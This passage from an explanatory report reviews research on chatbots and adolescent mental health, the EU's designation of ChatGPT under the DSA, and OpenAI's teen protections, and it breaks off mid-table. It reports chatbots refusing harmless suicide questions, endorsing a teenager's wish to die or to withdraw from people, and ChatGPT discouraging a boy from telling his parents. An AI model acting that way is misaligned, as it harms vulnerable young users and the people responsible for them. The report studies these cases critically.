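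*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* covers 20,847 people and links daily AI use to symptoms of depression. The link was generally modest but stronger among people aged 45 to 64. Daily users in that age group had 50% higher odds of at least moderate depression. The researchers could not tell whether the AI use or the symptoms came first, and a larger sample would not solve that problem.

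### Studies that follow the same people

Researchers who question the same children at least twice can check whether distress at the start predicts heavier reliance on AI later, whether reliance predicts later distress, or both.

The main study of this kind on minors followed 3,843 Chinese adolescents with an average age of 13. Nagata and colleagues report that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. Wanting to escape their feelings or connect with someone helped explain the link.

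This study is the best available evidence against the claim that chatbots are a major cause of adolescent depression. But it wasn't limited to generative AI, so it is a poor guide to what a year of personal conversations with ChatGPT might do. A lack of effect on average could also hide harm to some adolescents and benefit to others.

Because there is so little research on minors, some of the evidence has to come from studies of older or mixed-age groups, and their results are less reassuring. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the chatbot predicted lower wellbeing, and less contact with other people partly explained the link. However, only 37% of the original group took part the second time. If users whose lives had improved were more likely to leave both the app and the study,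 the results would make companionship look worse than it is.

The results of another year-long study, of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries, depended on how loneliness was measured. People who used chatbots more for social purposes later scored higher on a single question about emotional isolation. Chatbot use made no significant difference on a broader measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more.

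Benefit and harm can also occur together. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, students who felt more supported by chatbots were slightly less lonely at the next survey. A difference of one standard deviation in support, a typical gap between students, was associated with a loneliness score just under one point lower. But feeling supported also predicted slightly more social anxiety, which predicted more loneliness. The researchers warn against reading either result as cause and effect.

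### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides who uses the chatbot, so struggling people can't choose to be in one group. The largest group of these trials tests chatbots built to improve health. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 trials with 29,637 participants. Its target age range was 15 to 39, so it provides little evidence about younger teenagers and almost none about children.

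On average, the chatbots reduced distress by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.46). The typical person given a chatbot ended up less distressed than about 64% of those who weren't given one. That benefit is worthwhile given how cheap chatbots are, though some trials compared them with a waiting list, which makes almost any support look effective.

The result doesn't transfer to ChatGPT. Many of these chatbots select their replies from prepared material, and only that kind showed consistent benefits. Feng and colleagues judged the overall evidence inconclusive for generative systems, which compose new replies as ChatGPT does.

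Reviews also disagree about which symptoms improve. Feng and colleagues found that chatbots reduced anxiety by 0.37 standard deviations. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found that chatbots delivering this common form of talking therapy reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations across ten studies but had no significant effect on anxiety across eight.

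*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial that is closer to everyday companionship. Researchers assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

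However, with about 90 people in each group, the trial was likely to detect an effect only if it was roughly 0.4 standard deviations or larger. It could have missed an effect as large as the average benefit in Feng and colleagues' review. Three weeks is also too short to reveal a slow loss of friendships.

### Adolescents in distress

It is easier to test whether chatbots reply safely than to establish how they affect users. Zuromski and colleagues at Crisis Text Line, a US text-message crisis support service, reviewed tests involving suicide risk. Like Common Sense Media, they found that chatbots often miss the indirect remarks typical of adolescents. In one study that used only implicit signs of risk, chatbots responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time.

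AI companions tended to do worse than assistants. In one study, researchers posed as a teenage girl who used euphemisms to say she wanted to die, and 30% of the chatbots supported her wish. Nagata and colleagues cite a test in which 90% of companions and emotional-support chatbots backed a depressed adolescent's plan to withdraw from other people and talk only to AI.

Chatbots can also fail by being too cautious. Some refused harmless questions about suicide, and in one study only 4% of replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based advice on prevention. Many tests count a reply as good if it includes a helpline number, but nobody has checked whether young people use the numbers. Among interviewed adults who had turned to a chatbot during a crisis, none had called a crisis line, and some had found being referred to one distressing.

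None of the studies in the review by Zuromski and colleagues examined real conversations between young people and chatbots. Surveys cover real conversations, but their results differ widely. In a survey of 3,466 American adolescents described by Nagata and colleagues, 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. In Australia, only 4% of child users reported advice that condoned something harmful to them, although that question was broader. This gap suggests that results depend heavily on wording or on who takes part. Neither survey shows how many children acted on the advice.

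### What the Commission's panel found

The European Commission received its own assessment of the evidence in July 2026, a month before it designated ChatGPT. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had appointed Jörg Fegert, a child psychiatrist, and Maria Melchior, a research director at France's national institute of health, to chair a Special Panel on child safety online. The panel's original subject was social media, but the co-chairs widened it to other digital services, including AI companions.

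Fegert and Melchior's best-known conclusion in the evidence chapter of *Child safety online* is that much of the evidence of harm from social media is correlational and allows "no causal conclusions", but still justifies action. Their section on AI, which is about two pages long, draws on less research and is more tentative. In it, they describe "concerning signals" in media reports and early studies, including emotional attachment, dependence, symptoms resembling psychosis and incitement to suicide. They also mention possible benefits, such as fewer symptoms of depression, and call for more research.

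The references show that this evidence is at an early stage. The co-chairs' only source on incitement to suicide is a 2023 news report about an adult man. Their source on the benefit to people with depression is a review of chatbots used to promote mental health, which is no better a guide to a teenager's private use of ChatGPT. They give no reference for their statement that exploitation through AI can have severe and lasting consequences, including addictive behaviour and poor school results.

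A 2026 survey for France's data protection authority found that more than 86% of teenagers in France, Germany, Ireland and Sweden used AI tools, and that over half of those users discussed intimate topics or personal problems with them. Users were more likely than non-users to have symptoms of anxiety. However, the non-users were a small and probably unusual group, at fewer than 14% of teenagers, and a one-off survey leaves the direction of cause uncertain.

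### Deaths, lawsuits and a stabbing

Individual cases can show that something is possible, but not how common it is. Zuromski and colleagues describe two deaths by suicide. A 14-year-old boy died in 2024 after months of conversations in which a Character.AI chatbot discussed suicide with him at length without encouraging him to talk to his family or a professional. A 16-year-old boy died in 2025 after ChatGPT had discouraged him from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts. Both families sued.

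OpenAI denied in a November 2025 court filing that ChatGPT had caused the 16-year-old's death. It argued that he had been at risk for years before he used the chatbot, that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken its terms of use.

Chat records can show what ChatGPT wrote, including its referrals to help and the replies the family objects to, but not what the boy would have done without it. A civil court can still decide whether a company is responsible for a death, but its decision would concern one boy and one version of a product, so it wouldn't show whether chatbots raise or lower the number of teenage suicides.

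According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, four months after Florida did. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot fed delusions and in some cases assisted suicide or violence. OpenAI says that its protections for different age groups lead the industry and that it wants to work with the states on common policies. A court could decide whether OpenAI misled the public about safety without settling how chatbots affect children's mental health in general.

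The evidence on violence is even weaker. Kaun cites a stabbing in Finland in May 2025, when a teenage boy attacked three girls in his class after "reportedly" planning it with ChatGPT. In her slides for CCDH, she presents this case and a school shooting in Canada as evidence that plans made with chatbots "often" lead to real violence. Two cases can't show that this happens often, because nobody knows how many people discuss violence with a chatbot and never act. Even if the report about the boy is accurate, it doesn't show that he would have abandoned the attack without ChatGPT.

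### Whether to wait for proof

Fegert and Melchior argue that companies, not parents or regulators, should bear the burden of proof, and should have to show that a service is safe before offering it to children. Until then, they consider restrictions a reasonable precaution, even though the evidence of harm is incomplete.

*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) warns that researchers have too little access to the companies' data, and that the models change so quickly that findings can become outdated within months. A regulator that waited for a five-year study would get results about products that no longer existed.

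Some of the feared effects would also take years to appear. Researchers quoted in ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) worry that teenagers who take arguments with a partner to a chatbot will miss the practice that difficult conversations provide, and may come to expect constant agreement from friends. The teenagers in a study would be adults by the time it could confirm this. For now it is a theory supported by examples from young people, and the older evidence on therapy chatbots doesn't test it.

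Other researchers worry that alarm and regulation have moved ahead of the evidence. Zuromski and colleagues support regulating chatbots but point out that lawmakers are acting before research has established what a safe conversation with a young person looks like. A rule based on guesswork might reward a chatbot for printing a helpline number and ending the conversation. Nagata and colleagues find no evidence that chatbots directly cause suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and advise caution about highly publicised reports of psychosis. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* treats dependence and the displacement of human contact as documented in some groups but not yet measured as causal effects across the population.

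The more a measure would harm children if fears about chatbots turned out to be wrong, the more evidence it needs. Nagata and colleagues want chatbots to detect crises and refer users to mental health services, which would be worthwhile even if chatbots were harmless, provided the referrals worked. Barring teenagers from personal conversations with chatbots would need stronger evidence, because some teenagers say they have nobody else to talk to.

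## What the designation requires of OpenAI, and which conversations it reaches

From January 2027, the DSA requires OpenAI to look for risks that ChatGPT creates, including risks to minors, to reduce them, and to let auditors, regulators and some researchers check its work. It does not list things a chatbot must not say to a child. Lawyers disagree about whether the duties cover the whole product or only the part that searches the web, and how much the duties help a child who confides in ChatGPT depends on the answer.

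### Looking for risks

Article 34 of the DSA requires a company with a designated service to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" its systemic risks. OpenAI must complete the first assessment by the day the duties take effect and repeat it at least once a year.

Two entries in the list of risks concern minors. One covers fundamental rights, which include the rights of the child, according to *Digital Services Act* (2022), a page from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The other covers negative effects on the protection of minors and "serious negative consequences" for a person's physical and mental wellbeing. The second entry better fits a chatbot that writes a starvation diet or overlooks a teenager's crisis.

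OpenAI must consider how severe and how likely each risk is. Outside tests such as CCDH's can't measure how often children raise dangerous subjects. OpenAI has the conversations, so it could find out if it can tell which users are minors.

The assessment must also examine how parts of the service affect the risks. These include its algorithms, content moderation, advertising, data handling, and terms of use and their enforcement. For ChatGPT, that would cover the language model, the memory feature and the rule against users under 13.

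A yearly assessment is infrequent for ChatGPT, whose model can change several times a year. Article 34 partly addresses this by requiring a new assessment before a company introduces any function "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. A feature that let ChatGPT remember more of a child's earlier chats could well qualify. It is less clear whether a new model in the same app would, and OpenAI would be the first to decide.

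OpenAI already publishes safety reports on its models, but it chooses what to test and what counts as a pass. Before the designation, Mathias Vermeulen of the consultancy AWO predicted that "a simple copy/paste job" of OpenAI's existing work wouldn't be enough, according to the business news site PYMNTS.

### Reducing them

Once OpenAI has identified a risk, Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against it. The article lists eleven kinds of measure a company might take. One is targeted protection of children's rights, "including age verification and parental control tools", and tools that help minors report abuse or find support.

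This doesn't oblige OpenAI to verify anyone's age, because the article introduces its list of measures with "may include, where applicable", and the entry on children ends with "as appropriate". OpenAI may choose other measures if they are effective. It already has parental controls and a system that estimates age, so the Commission will probably have to judge whether those work well enough.

Some of the more general entries on the list, such as changing a service's design and testing its algorithms, could do as much for children. Chatbots tend to miss warning signs in longer conversations, so OpenAI could test ChatGPT on long conversations before each release and delay any release that fails.

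Article 35 also requires companies to consider how their measures affect fundamental rights. OpenAI could reasonably reject a measure that made ChatGPT end every conversation in which a teenager mentioned being sad. The measure would reduce bad advice, but it would also cut off teenagers who were asking for information or had nobody else to talk to.

### Audits, data and public reports

OpenAI must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors can't have sold OpenAI other services related to the matters being audited in the previous 12 months, and their fee can't depend on the result. They give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and with either of the last two they must recommend specific improvements. OpenAI chooses its own auditors, as Olaizola Rosenblat points out.

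OpenAI must also have an internal compliance function separate from its other operations, and regulators can require the company to hand over data, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data, as Vermeulen and Lemoine describe. Vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks or to check whether a company's measures are adequate. Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, have a right to data publicly accessible on the service's interface. That right is of little use for studying children's chats, because they are private.

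The route for vetted researchers could fill a gap in the evidence. Zuromski and colleagues found no study of suicide risk that had examined real conversations between young people and chatbots, and OpenAI has a great many such conversations. A researcher could ask for anonymised data on how often teenagers' conversations turn to self-harm and how ChatGPT replies. Privacy would be a serious obstacle, and OpenAI could refuse by arguing that its duties don't cover ordinary chat. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to study whether the AI summaries in Google Search take readers away from news sites.

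Article 38 fits chatbots awkwardly. It requires a designated service that recommends content to offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling. Olaizola Rosenblat argues that ChatGPT's memory should count as profiling, so a setting that turns memory off might satisfy the rule. But ChatGPT would still adapt its answers to everything the user had revealed earlier in the same conversation, so a child who mentions a diagnosis, a school and a quarrel in one conversation would gain almost nothing from this option.

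Article 39 requires a public register of advertisements. Advertisers on ChatGPT can supply "context hints" that describe the conversations where they want their ads to appear. If OpenAI had to publish these hints, anyone could check whether a company had asked to advertise beside conversations about symptoms or family trouble. Olaizola Rosenblat expects OpenAI to argue that the register needn't include the hints. Among children, the register matters mainly for those OpenAI mistakes for adults.

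OpenAI must also report publicly on its content moderation twice a year.

### Supervision, fines and what the public can see

The Commission, which supervises ChatGPT together with Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, can impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover under Article 74.

*Searching for Answers* (2026), an article on the German constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, says DSA investigations usually take 18 to 24 months. If the Commission opened one in January 2027, it would therefore reach a decision between July 2028 and January 2029, when a child who is 14 now would be about 16. The article also warns that the Commission, which enforces the DSA, is a political body. The United States has treated the EU's digital rules as discrimination against American companies and imposed visa bans on EU officials involved in them, so the Commission may feel pressure to go slowly.

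Before January, the public can see little beyond OpenAI's user numbers, its transparency reports and the Commission's announcement. The Commission had not published the decision itself by 4 September, according to *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026), so the first legal commentary had to rely on a press release.

The first risk assessment won't become public in January either. OpenAI sends it to the Commission, but Article 42 lets the company delay publication until three months after it receives its audit report. If the first audit report arrives a year after the duties begin, parents and researchers may have to wait until about April 2028 to read what OpenAI concluded about minors. The company can also leave confidential information out of the published version.

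### The rule on minors that applies only to platforms

The DSA's specific rule on protecting minors, Article 28, doesn't bind ChatGPT as a search engine, because the DSA treats search engines and online platforms as separate categories. Article 28(1) requires "providers of online platforms accessible to minors" to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors.

The omission looks deliberate, because lawmakers evidently named search engines where they wanted to include them. Article 24, in the same part of the law, requires companies to publish user numbers "for each online platform or online search engine", and the rules for designated services mention search engines throughout.

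The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors have the same limit, because Article 28 allows the Commission to issue them to assist "providers of online platforms". They are not strictly binding even on platforms, but they show what the Commission expects, such as making children's accounts private by default and putting safeguards around any chatbot built into the platform. The guidelines therefore address a teenager's use of My AI inside Snapchat, but not her use of ChatGPT, even if she asks both the same thing.

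| DSA provision | What it requires | Does it bind ChatGPT as a designated search engine? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 25 | No deceptive or manipulative interface design | No |
| Article 28(1) | A high level of privacy, safety and security for minors | No |
| Article 28(2) | No ads based on profiling to users known to be minors | No |
| Article 34 | Yearly assessment of risks, including risks to minors | Yes |
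| Article 35 | Effective measures against those risks | Yes |

The gap is smaller than the table may suggest, because the Commission can push for many of the same protections under Article 35 and is free to use the 2025 guidelines to help judge whether OpenAI's measures are reasonable. But Article 28 requires a result for minors from the start, while under Article 35 OpenAI must first identify a risk in its own assessment and then has considerable freedom in how it responds.

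OpenAI's advertising policy currently does what Article 28(2) would require, but OpenAI could change it. It could matter more that Article 25 does not apply, given how many Australian children reported controlling behaviour by chatbots. Even on a platform, where Article 25 would apply, it is unclear whether a chatbot's own words count as the design of an "interface". EU consumer law, which prohibits unfair commercial practices, may cover some of this behaviour instead.

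Article 14(3) separately requires services aimed mainly at minors, or used mostly by them, to explain their terms in a way that minors can understand. This includes search engines, but ChatGPT has users of all ages, so the requirement almost certainly doesn't apply to it.

### Only the search, or all of ChatGPT

Because Article 28 does not apply, any protection for children has to come from Articles 34 and 35. Both refer to a company's "service", and the announcement did not fully settle what that service is.

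The Commission named ChatGPT as a whole, although the user figure behind the decision counts only ChatGPT search. The law professor Joris van Hoboken had already called the scope of any designation a critical question, PYMNTS reported. The Commission's phrase "hybrid service" means that ChatGPT does more than search, but it doesn't establish whether the additional duties apply to everything else ChatGPT does.

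#### The narrow reading

Politico's Eliza Gkritsi and Pieter Haeck reported in September that the designation leaves ChatGPT's actual conversations largely uncovered. Stan gives the example of a user who asks for the names of the candidates in a local election. The DSA should apply to that answer, but it may not apply if the user then discusses with ChatGPT whom to vote for, even though misinformation could just as easily come up there. Emotional dependence, which the member of the European Parliament Christel Schaldemose raises in Stan's article, would also tend to develop outside search.

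One argument for this reading is that the Commission designates a platform or search engine based on how many people use it, and OpenAI reported only its search users. It would be odd for the Commission to regulate a function whose users it had not counted.

The legal scholar Joan Barata took a stricter view in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean*, published while the Commission was still deciding. He argued that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search, and that tools that merely help people search should be kept apart from those that deliver elaborated answers, "even if originally based on search". On that view, even an answer that ChatGPT composes from web pages might not count as search. The Commission has since rejected at least that part of the argument.

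The Commission's approach gives the narrow reading some support. Burges Salmon, a law firm, concludes from the designations that the Commission looks at what a service does rather than what its owner calls it. The Verfassungsblog article defended designation on similar grounds. If function is what matters, it is natural to consider each function separately, and comforting a teenager is a different function from searching the web.

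The Commission may have had another reason for classing ChatGPT as a search engine. Platform law rests on "safe harbour", the principle that a company isn't liable for material its users upload. Stan argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that the model's output was someone else's content, which OpenAI might have welcomed. Marco Bassini of Tilburg University, in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, sees a similar problem with the search label, because the law also treats search engines as neutral intermediaries for other people's content. ChatGPT writes most of its own content, so the search label reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

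#### The broad reading

Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could be included because Article 34 covers risks from the design or functioning of a service "and its related systems", and chat could be a related system of the search. The Commission's announcement uses similar words about its investigative powers, but adds "where applicable".

They also argue that even if the chat isn't a related system, OpenAI must examine how its model is designed and used, because the model shapes the information that millions of people receive. They think this will matter most for certain risks, including those to minors and to mental wellbeing.

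The text fits their main argument well. The same language model determines when to search, writes the answer and continues the conversation afterwards, so it is hard to call the model unrelated to the search. If the model is a related system, Article 34 covers risks that stem from its functioning, with no exception for when it isn't searching.

This argument may cover too many services, however. Google uses its Gemini models to generate the AI summaries in Google Search. If sharing a model is enough to make one service a related system of another, Google's separate Gemini chatbot might count as a related system of Google Search and would have come under the strictest rules without its own designation. A court could hesitate to accept that. OpenAI's position differs in one respect, because its search and chat are in the same app and often in the same conversation.

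Vermeulen and Lemoine also note that the Commission designated Snapchat by name, though the designation covered its social network and not its messaging. They use this to explain why the decision on ChatGPT doesn't appear to separate the product's functions. The comparison supports the narrow reading at least as much, since it shows that a designation can name a whole app and apply to only part of it.

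Bassini leaves open whether the Commission will apply the DSA to just the search features or to all of ChatGPT. But he expects the Commission to be able to require in-app measures to protect users' wellbeing, possibly including emergency mechanisms for people in immediate danger. Such measures would be of little use if they worked only during a web search.

#### Search engine and platform at once

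*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026), published six months before the designation, went further. It proposed treating ChatGPT as both a search engine and an online platform, and having OpenAI assess the risks of both.

Lorente and Gardhouse first extend the idea of search. Without web access, ChatGPT still answers questions from its training data, much of which came from the internet. They argue that this serves the same purpose as looking things up, so excluding it would put form above substance. They would also count all ChatGPT users towards the 45 million threshold, partly because the system automatically determines when to search. They cite a 2025 estimate that it searched the web for 46% of prompts. If that is still roughly right, counting only prompts that trigger a web search leaves out more than half of what people type, and probably a larger share of their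 personal conversations.

The argument is convincing for a question about the causes of the First World War, which ChatGPT can answer equally well from its training data or from the web. It is weaker for a teenager who writes that nobody likes her, because she isn't looking for information, and keeping someone company isn't the purpose of a search engine, even under a broad definition.

Their second step concerns custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and can publish for others to find and use. These resemble content that people post on other platforms, and Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that most of them meet the legal definition. Ordinary chats don't, because OpenAI stores them but doesn't make them available to the public.

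This matters for children because Article 28 isn't limited to the largest services. If custom GPTs make part of ChatGPT an online platform, OpenAI would have to ensure a high level of safety for minors there. A role-play character built by a stranger could then come under Article 28, while the standard ChatGPT would remain outside it. The Commission would also need evidence of 45 million users to designate that part as a very large platform, and Lorente and Gardhouse found no public user figure for custom GPTs.

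The Commission did not adopt the proposal. It used "hybrid" to describe a chatbot that is also a search engine, rather than a search engine that is also a platform.

### One conversation under each reading

Suppose a 14-year-old boy in Dublin asks ChatGPT for the latest unemployment figures for a geography assignment. ChatGPT searches the web and gives him the numbers with links. When he then writes that he will fail anyway, that he is worthless and that his family would be happier without him, ChatGPT replies without searching.

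| Reading | The homework answer | The talk about feeling worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Only retrieval (Stan, after Politico) | OpenAI must assess and reduce risks to minors, such as false information or links to harmful pages | No duty under Articles 34 and 35 |
| Chat as a related system (Vermeulen and Lemoine) | The same | OpenAI must assess and reduce risks to minors' wellbeing |
| All of ChatGPT (left open by Il Sole 24 Ore's Bassini) | The same | The same duty, because the chat is part of the service |
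| Search engine and platform (Lorente and Gardhouse) | The same | The same duty, plus the risks of custom GPTs if he is using one |

None of the readings gives the boy a right to a particular reply. The duties concern risks across the service, so one bad answer wouldn't by itself put OpenAI in breach. Under any of the broader readings, though, the company would have to find out how often minors write things like this and how often ChatGPT misses what they mean. It would then have to take effective steps to reduce those failures, such as retraining the model on indirect warning signs or offering an Irish helpline. Auditors would examine that work, and the Commission could fine OpenAI if the work was inadequate.

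Under the narrow reading, OpenAI might well do all of this anyway, because it has strong reasons to avoid another death or lawsuit. But it would be free to stop, and the auditors would have no reason to examine these measures.

Under Vermeulen and Lemoine's fallback argument, the designation would affect the boy indirectly. If an assessment of search answers led OpenAI to make its model less agreeable or more likely to detect distress, his conversations would use the changed model too.

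The narrow reading would be hard to apply, as a small change to the example shows. If ChatGPT had looked up a local counselling service before giving the second answer, that answer would have involved a search too, and the DSA would apply to it. The boy might not notice the difference, and he didn't choose it. OpenAI could also reduce its legal duties by switching off web search in sensitive conversations, which might make the replies worse.

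Snapchat users can at least see the split between public posts and private messages. ChatGPT has no such visible split, which gives the Commission a good practical reason to examine the whole conversation but doesn't prove that the law allows it to.

A specific dispute will probably settle which conversations the designation covers. The Commission could ask OpenAI for information about its chats with minors, or find the first risk assessment too narrow, and OpenAI could then object. OpenAI didn't contest the search engine label, but Amazon and Zalando have both challenged their designations in the EU courts, so a legal challenge over scope would not be unusual.

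### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI models and the systems built on them, still covers whatever the DSA leaves out. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation* describes the two laws as separate layers. The AI Act covers OpenAI's general-purpose models and AI-generated content, while the DSA covers ChatGPT as a service.

Three parts of the AI Act are relevant to the boy's second message. One requires chatbots to make clear that they are machines, unless that is obvious. The boy presumably knows this already, and most children who confide in ChatGPT don't mistake it for a person.

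The Act also bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age and so distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that used a lonely child's attachment to keep him from his friends might break this rule. The ban would not cover a chatbot that only failed to detect his distress, which is the failure testers have found most often in long conversations.

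The third part applies to the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI. They must assess and reduce "systemic risks" from those models and report serious incidents. The DSA uses the same term, but in the AI Act it refers to large-scale effects of a model's most advanced capabilities. The EU's code of practice for these companies concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation. Damage to teenagers' mental health could in principle qualify if it were widespread enough, but the code doesn't single it out the way Article 34 of the DSA singles out minors.

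The AI Act's strictest rules for AI systems apply to a list of "high-risk" uses, which includes grading students and selecting job applicants but not ordinary conversation.

Recital 119 of the AI Act, one of the introductory recitals that connect it to the DSA, describes a chatbot that searches the web and combines the results with its existing knowledge. Lorente and Gardhouse cite it as evidence that lawmakers wanted the search category to keep up with technology. The recital helps explain why ChatGPT qualifies as a search engine, but because it describes a chatbot that searches, it offers little support for including conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web.

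Under Recital 118, AI models embedded in a designated service fall under the DSA's risk management rules, and the company should be presumed to have met the corresponding duties in the AI Act unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. If the DSA applies to all of ChatGPT, OpenAI can therefore deal with most risks to its users in one assessment. If it applies only to search, the presumption should also cover only search, and OpenAI couldn't use its DSA assessment to show that it had dealt with the risks of the chat.

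Bassini argues that the designation makes up for a missing rule, because no other regulation requires a company to assess and reduce systemic risks in the application people use. *Governing AI Search*, a report by AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates algorithms, finds shortcomings in both laws even for AI search, the function the designation most clearly covers.

If the narrow reading prevails, neither law will clearly require OpenAI to assess each year how conversations like the boy's affect minors. The Commission could close that gap with new legislation, and its proposed EU KIDS Act covers chatbots whether or not they search the web.

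## Age checks, parental controls and the teen version of ChatGPT

OpenAI already treats teenagers' conversations differently from adults', regardless of what the DSA ends up requiring. To do this, a company first needs age assurance, which means any method of establishing how old a user is. It then has to adapt the service for the minors it identifies, for example by changing the model's replies, the features they can use or the information their parents receive.

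On 18 August 2026 OpenAI brought its measures together as ChatGPT for Teens. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a test report by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of Common Sense Media, describes the teen version as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers (programs that sort messages by content) and interface features. OpenAI switches these on for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds, rather than offering a separate app or model.

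### From a stated age to a selfie

New users state their age when they register. OpenAI gives the teen version to users who say they are 13 to 17 and to anyone its software estimates to be under 18, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Users can easily lie about their age when they register. The institute's testers invented an age for every account, and ChatGPT never asked them for proof.

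OpenAI uses age prediction to catch teenagers who claim to be adults. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the software considers the topics a person discusses, how long the account has existed, when it is active, how its use changes over time and what age the user stated. The company says it defaults to the safer version when it is unsure. It also updates its estimates, so an account can move into the teen version after months as an adult one.

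An adult whom the software mistakes for a teenager gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. Persona, an outside company, then asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. If the check succeeds, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops predicting that person's age. Anyone who ignores the prompt can keep using ChatGPT with the protections on.

Age checks are stricter in Italy. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, users there must verify their age by a deadline, and the company has deactivated the accounts of those who missed it.

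### What a linked parent can do

Either the parent or the teenager can invite the other to link accounts, and the other has to accept. The parent can then turn off features such as voice and image generation. "Quiet hours" block ChatGPT at times the parent chooses. During "study hours", new chats start in a mode that guides a student with hints and questions instead of just giving the answer. Both schedules are off by default. A parent may also be able to turn off the filter for sensitive content, so linking accounts could weaken that protection.

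OpenAI introduced alerts to parents in September 2025, at first for suicide, self-harm and violence. Alerts about eating disorders, which it announced with the teen version, began on 10 September 2026. For violence, OpenAI alerts parents if it permanently closes the teenager's account, and it is gradually adding alerts for temporary suspensions and for conversations that ChatGPT ends. It warns that the alerts are not real-time monitoring and may miss some concerns.

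### How the replies are supposed to change

Under OpenAI's published rules for its models, ChatGPT should avoid romantic talk with users under 18. It should not lead them to rely on it emotionally, or suggest to them that it is conscious or can feel things. It should also refuse to engage in first-person sexual or violent role play with them, even if it isn't graphic. OpenAI has also added reminders to take breaks, warnings before some image uploads and pop-ups that steer homework requests towards study mode.

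The rule on dependence matters because controlling behaviour was the most common kind of harmful interaction in the Australian survey. A chatbot that followed the rule would not tell a child that nobody else understood them.

### Which parts are available in the EU

OpenAI says parental controls are available to all ChatGPT users and lists them among the measures in *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots*. The teen version seems to be available too. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) reported a global rollout from 18 August, with full availability in Australia three weeks later. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Teens* names no excluded countries.

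It is less clear whether age prediction operates in the EU. In January OpenAI said the system would arrive there "in the coming weeks". The company now tells Italian users that verifying their age with Persona exempts them from prediction, which suggests the system operates in Italy. Its help pages neither give a launch date for the other member states nor exclude them.

### A child taken for an adult, an adult taken for a child

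The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's system had classified minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases. About 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week. If the rate applied to all of them, the number of minors taken for adults would be:

0.12 × 100 million = 12 million

The true number could be lower, because a teenager who gives her real age goes into the teen version anyway. But the error rate may be higher among teenagers who lie about their age, since the software uses the stated age as one of its signals. OpenAI may also have improved the system since March.

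ChatGPT's age detection also mistakes some adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version, but neither the article nor OpenAI's help pages give an error rate. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users in September. If about 900 million of them were adults, each percentage point of error would put about nine million adults in the teen version.

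With a given set of signals, if OpenAI requires less evidence before treating a user as a minor, it will catch more children but also inconvenience more adults by mistaking them for minors. Requiring more evidence will have the opposite effect.

An adult wrongly placed in the teen version is also more likely to get the error corrected, because they get an email and have a reason to respond. A child in the adult version gets no message and may prefer to stay there.

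The institute's testers tried to get several accounts registered to 19-year-olds moved to the teen version by acting like young teenagers. They sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats over seven days, mentioning middle school, puberty and locker combinations. ChatGPT acknowledged that the user was 13, but none of the accounts were moved.

In *Not safe for kids*, Fried (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the system deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks, during which users get some extra protection, though less than in the teen version. A seven-day test is too short to show that this process fails, but it does show that a child who says she is 13 can spend a week without the full protections. That seems hard to justify when the model has already registered her age.

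### The same prompts before and after the launch

Common Sense Media published the institute's report on 7 October. Its testers had put about 2,000 prompts to ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts between 13 July and 17 August, before the teen version existed. They ran the prompts again between 25 August and 28 September. The accounts had registered ages from 13 to 17 and included both free and paid accounts, some linked to a parent. All were based in the San Francisco Bay Area, so a teenager in the EU might see different results.

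The prompts included 390 about mental health. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of these called for a crisis resource, and the testers compared the replies given to 13-year-olds' accounts.

| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
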